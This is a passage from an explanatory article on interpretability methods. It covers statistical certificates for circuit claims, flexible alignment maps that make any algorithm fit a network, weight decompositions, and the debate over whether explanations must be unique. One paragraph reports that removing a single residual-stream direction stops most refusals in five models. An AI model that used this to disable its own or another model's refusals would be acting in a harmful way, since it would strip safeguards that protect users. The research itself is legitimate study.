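The minimum picks out the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum picks the best way to divide the trials. He and colleagues prove two results:

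- If D* is zero, no certificate asserts the claim with a probability above α, however many trials there are.
- If D* is positive, every certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If D* is 0.01, the experiment needs at least 3/0.01 = 300 interventions on average. The certificates that He and colleagues tested on circuits needed 3.5 to 19 times the lower bound.

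The two models of the Dallas prompt show how D* can be zero. Suppose we are testing the claim that the Texas step supplies more than half of the support for Austin. If every trial uses the strong swap, both models always answer "Sacramento", so repeating the trial doesn't help distinguish them. Adding the weaker swap distinguishes them immediately. For the same reason, D* is zero for any experiment that only compares the outputs of two networks that compute the same function.

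Even with the right experiment, a claim takes many trials to establish when the true rate is close to the threshold. Suppose we want to show that an intervention succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. If its true success rate is 95 per cent, D* is about 0.017 and the bound is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91 per cent, D* is about 0.0006 and the bound is over 5,000. Interpretability researchers commonly estimate the rate on a batch of prompts and compare the estimate with the threshold. He and colleagues found that this procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

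### Audits of circuits in language models

He and colleagues applied the theory to sets of attention heads. One of their tasks is *indirect-object identification*, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". As in their tests on recurrent networks, they copied activations from one run into another, here the outputs of a chosen set of heads, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that passes this test often enough.

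GPT-2 small needed three heads to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Five other models with the same architecture, trained by one recipe and differing only in their seeds, needed two. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five still needed two heads, but others needed three. All six models were 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate on the task.

The researchers then audited seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. They first searched for promising sets of heads. Before the main experiment, they registered each claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", with a prediction of how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89 per cent of these, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

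Showing that no smaller set of heads was enough meant ruling out every such set. Testing every head in a model individually took about a thousand interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

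In one audit, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops most refusals in five models that usually refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. The certificates needed only 120 to 200 interventions.

All these claims are about heads, hidden units and a direction in the residual stream, which are parts of the original models. None is about a transcoder's features, so the 220 certificates don't count as successes for attribution graphs. He and colleagues note that their method would also apply to sparse features, because it needs only a series of successes and failures. A certificate is valid however the researchers found their candidate, so they could use a surrogate to find candidates. If the surrogate were poor, they would waste interventions on bad candidates, but the claims they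 certified would be no less reliable.

But the certified claim would be modest, for example that changing the original along certain directions gives the predicted answer more than 90 per cent of the time. It would not establish that the features are units of the original or that the graph's edges are steps in the original's computation. The gap between these claims is smallest for features that copy a single neuron, since a researcher can change the neuron itself and compare the effects.

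### When a flexible map makes any algorithm fit

Many researchers use interventions to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They choose an *alignment map*, which translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables and back. They change a variable in the algorithm, use the map to make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two give the same answer. The share of matching answers is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If the answers match for every intervention, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

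The result depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function within each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as with strings of text.
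- Different inputs always lead to different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

A map can make the wrong algorithm fit a network. Suppose a network is only a lookup table from cities to the capitals of their U.S. states, and its internal state records the city. We test the algorithm "find the U.S. state, then find its capital". The map can translate the network's internal state for Dallas into the pair (Texas, Dallas), since the city determines the U.S. state. Now we replace Texas with California and translate (California, Dallas) back. No input produces this pair, so the map can send it to any unused internal state, including one from which the network answers "Sacramento". The test succeeds, but the map performed the steps that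 the algorithm attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for the Pythia models, a public series of language models, using an algorithm for indirect-object identification that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched the two smallest models, which never learn the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

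In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, a linear map matched the tested algorithm well in early layers and much less well in the third. This difference disappeared with a non-linear map, so the choice of map could have affected whether a researcher concluded that the network computes the comparison in its early layers.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to extreme overfitting. A map they trained on one set of names failed on others. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check. So is testing networks with random weights, because if a random network passes, passing is not evidence of a learned algorithm. Neither check determines how flexible a map should be. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, which is the dilemma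 in the paper's title.

The Dallas test is much less flexible than these maps. The CLT's features write in fixed directions, and its training did not reward successful swaps, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on the results of the interventions. Lindsey and colleagues still had some freedom because they chose the groups of features, the layer and the strength. They could reduce that freedom by fixing these choices on a few cities and then testing the swap on others.

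### Decomposing the original's own weights

Another approach avoids the foreign architecture by splitting the original network's weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that looks for components that add up to the original weights, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible on any input. According to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same three goals by a different method. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of matrices that each have one read direction and one write direction, and trained the decomposition so that removing any combination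 of the parts not needed for an input barely changes the output. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and each token needed 205 on average. Every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights, so no part can perform a computation that the original architecture could not.

Staying within the architecture does not make the parts unique. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of the projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also the sum of the projections onto (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both descriptions give the same weights, so only the additional requirements can provide a reason to choose one over the other.

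Those requirements leave some choices open. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition that has a separate component for each training example and reproduces every output. Requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded parts is removed rules this out, because the leftover components would interfere with one another. But their own decomposition only partly meets this condition. When they searched for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They do not want complete robustness, since a search can add up many tiny, irrelevant effects, but they have not settled how much is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is.

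There is some evidence of stability. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts as the number available varied from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they had. This is encouraging, but a stable number doesn't by itself show that each run found the same parts.

### Does there have to be one explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether this remaining freedom is a problem. Some want to find the one true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found many error-free explanations of very small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and they point out that interpretability researchers often assume a unique explanation without saying so. If two explanations propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, they can't both describe how the network computes it, and a reader who has both may feel that neither provides understanding.

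Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is a sufficient remedy. They ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest using stricter causal tests, which would also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, and combining several independent criteria.

Others consider an explanation good if it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it, so several explanations may be equally good. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

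Researchers holding the two views disagreed about interventions like the Dallas swap. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a network along a chosen direction can activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part in normal runs. The output then changes as predicted, but the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, among other things, such an explanation still allows prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the disagreement goes away once each side states what it wants an explanation for. That settles how to use the word "explanation", but someone who plans to disable a mechanism still needs to know whether the pathway is dormant, because disabling a dormant pathway would change nothing.

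Sun and Toneva instead propose testing whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are closer every time, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, which means the models are indistinguishable.

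On indirect-object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva infer that, for this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion. The larger Pythia models use more components to carry out the same algorithm, so a difference in circuit size like those He and colleagues certified need not mean that the algorithms differ.

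The same question suits surrogates well, since it doesn't require matching weights or widths. But the existing test is weak here because a transcoder's training already pushes it to reproduce the original's activations. A CLT that skips a step can still give the correct output at every layer, so comparing those outputs would show no difference. A fair test would also have to compare how the two models respond to interventions. The test also requires knowing in advance which components matter for the task.

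The three views lead to different verdicts on claims that someone might draw from the Dallas graph or a similar one:

| Claim | One true mechanism | Prediction and control | Shared interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap makes Haiku answer "Sacramento" | Holds, as a fact about Haiku | Holds, and is useful | Holds, but does not establish a shared interpretation |
| Haiku identifies the state on the way to the answer | Supported, but its share of the work is unknown | Holds as far as it predicts new swaps | Plausible, but needs a comparison of the two models |
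| The graph's features and edges are Haiku's own steps | Not established | Not needed | Not needed if both models follow the same broader method |
| Haiku has no other route to the answer | Not established, and the graph itself includes a shortcut | Fails if disabling the Texas step leaves the answer unchanged | Not established |
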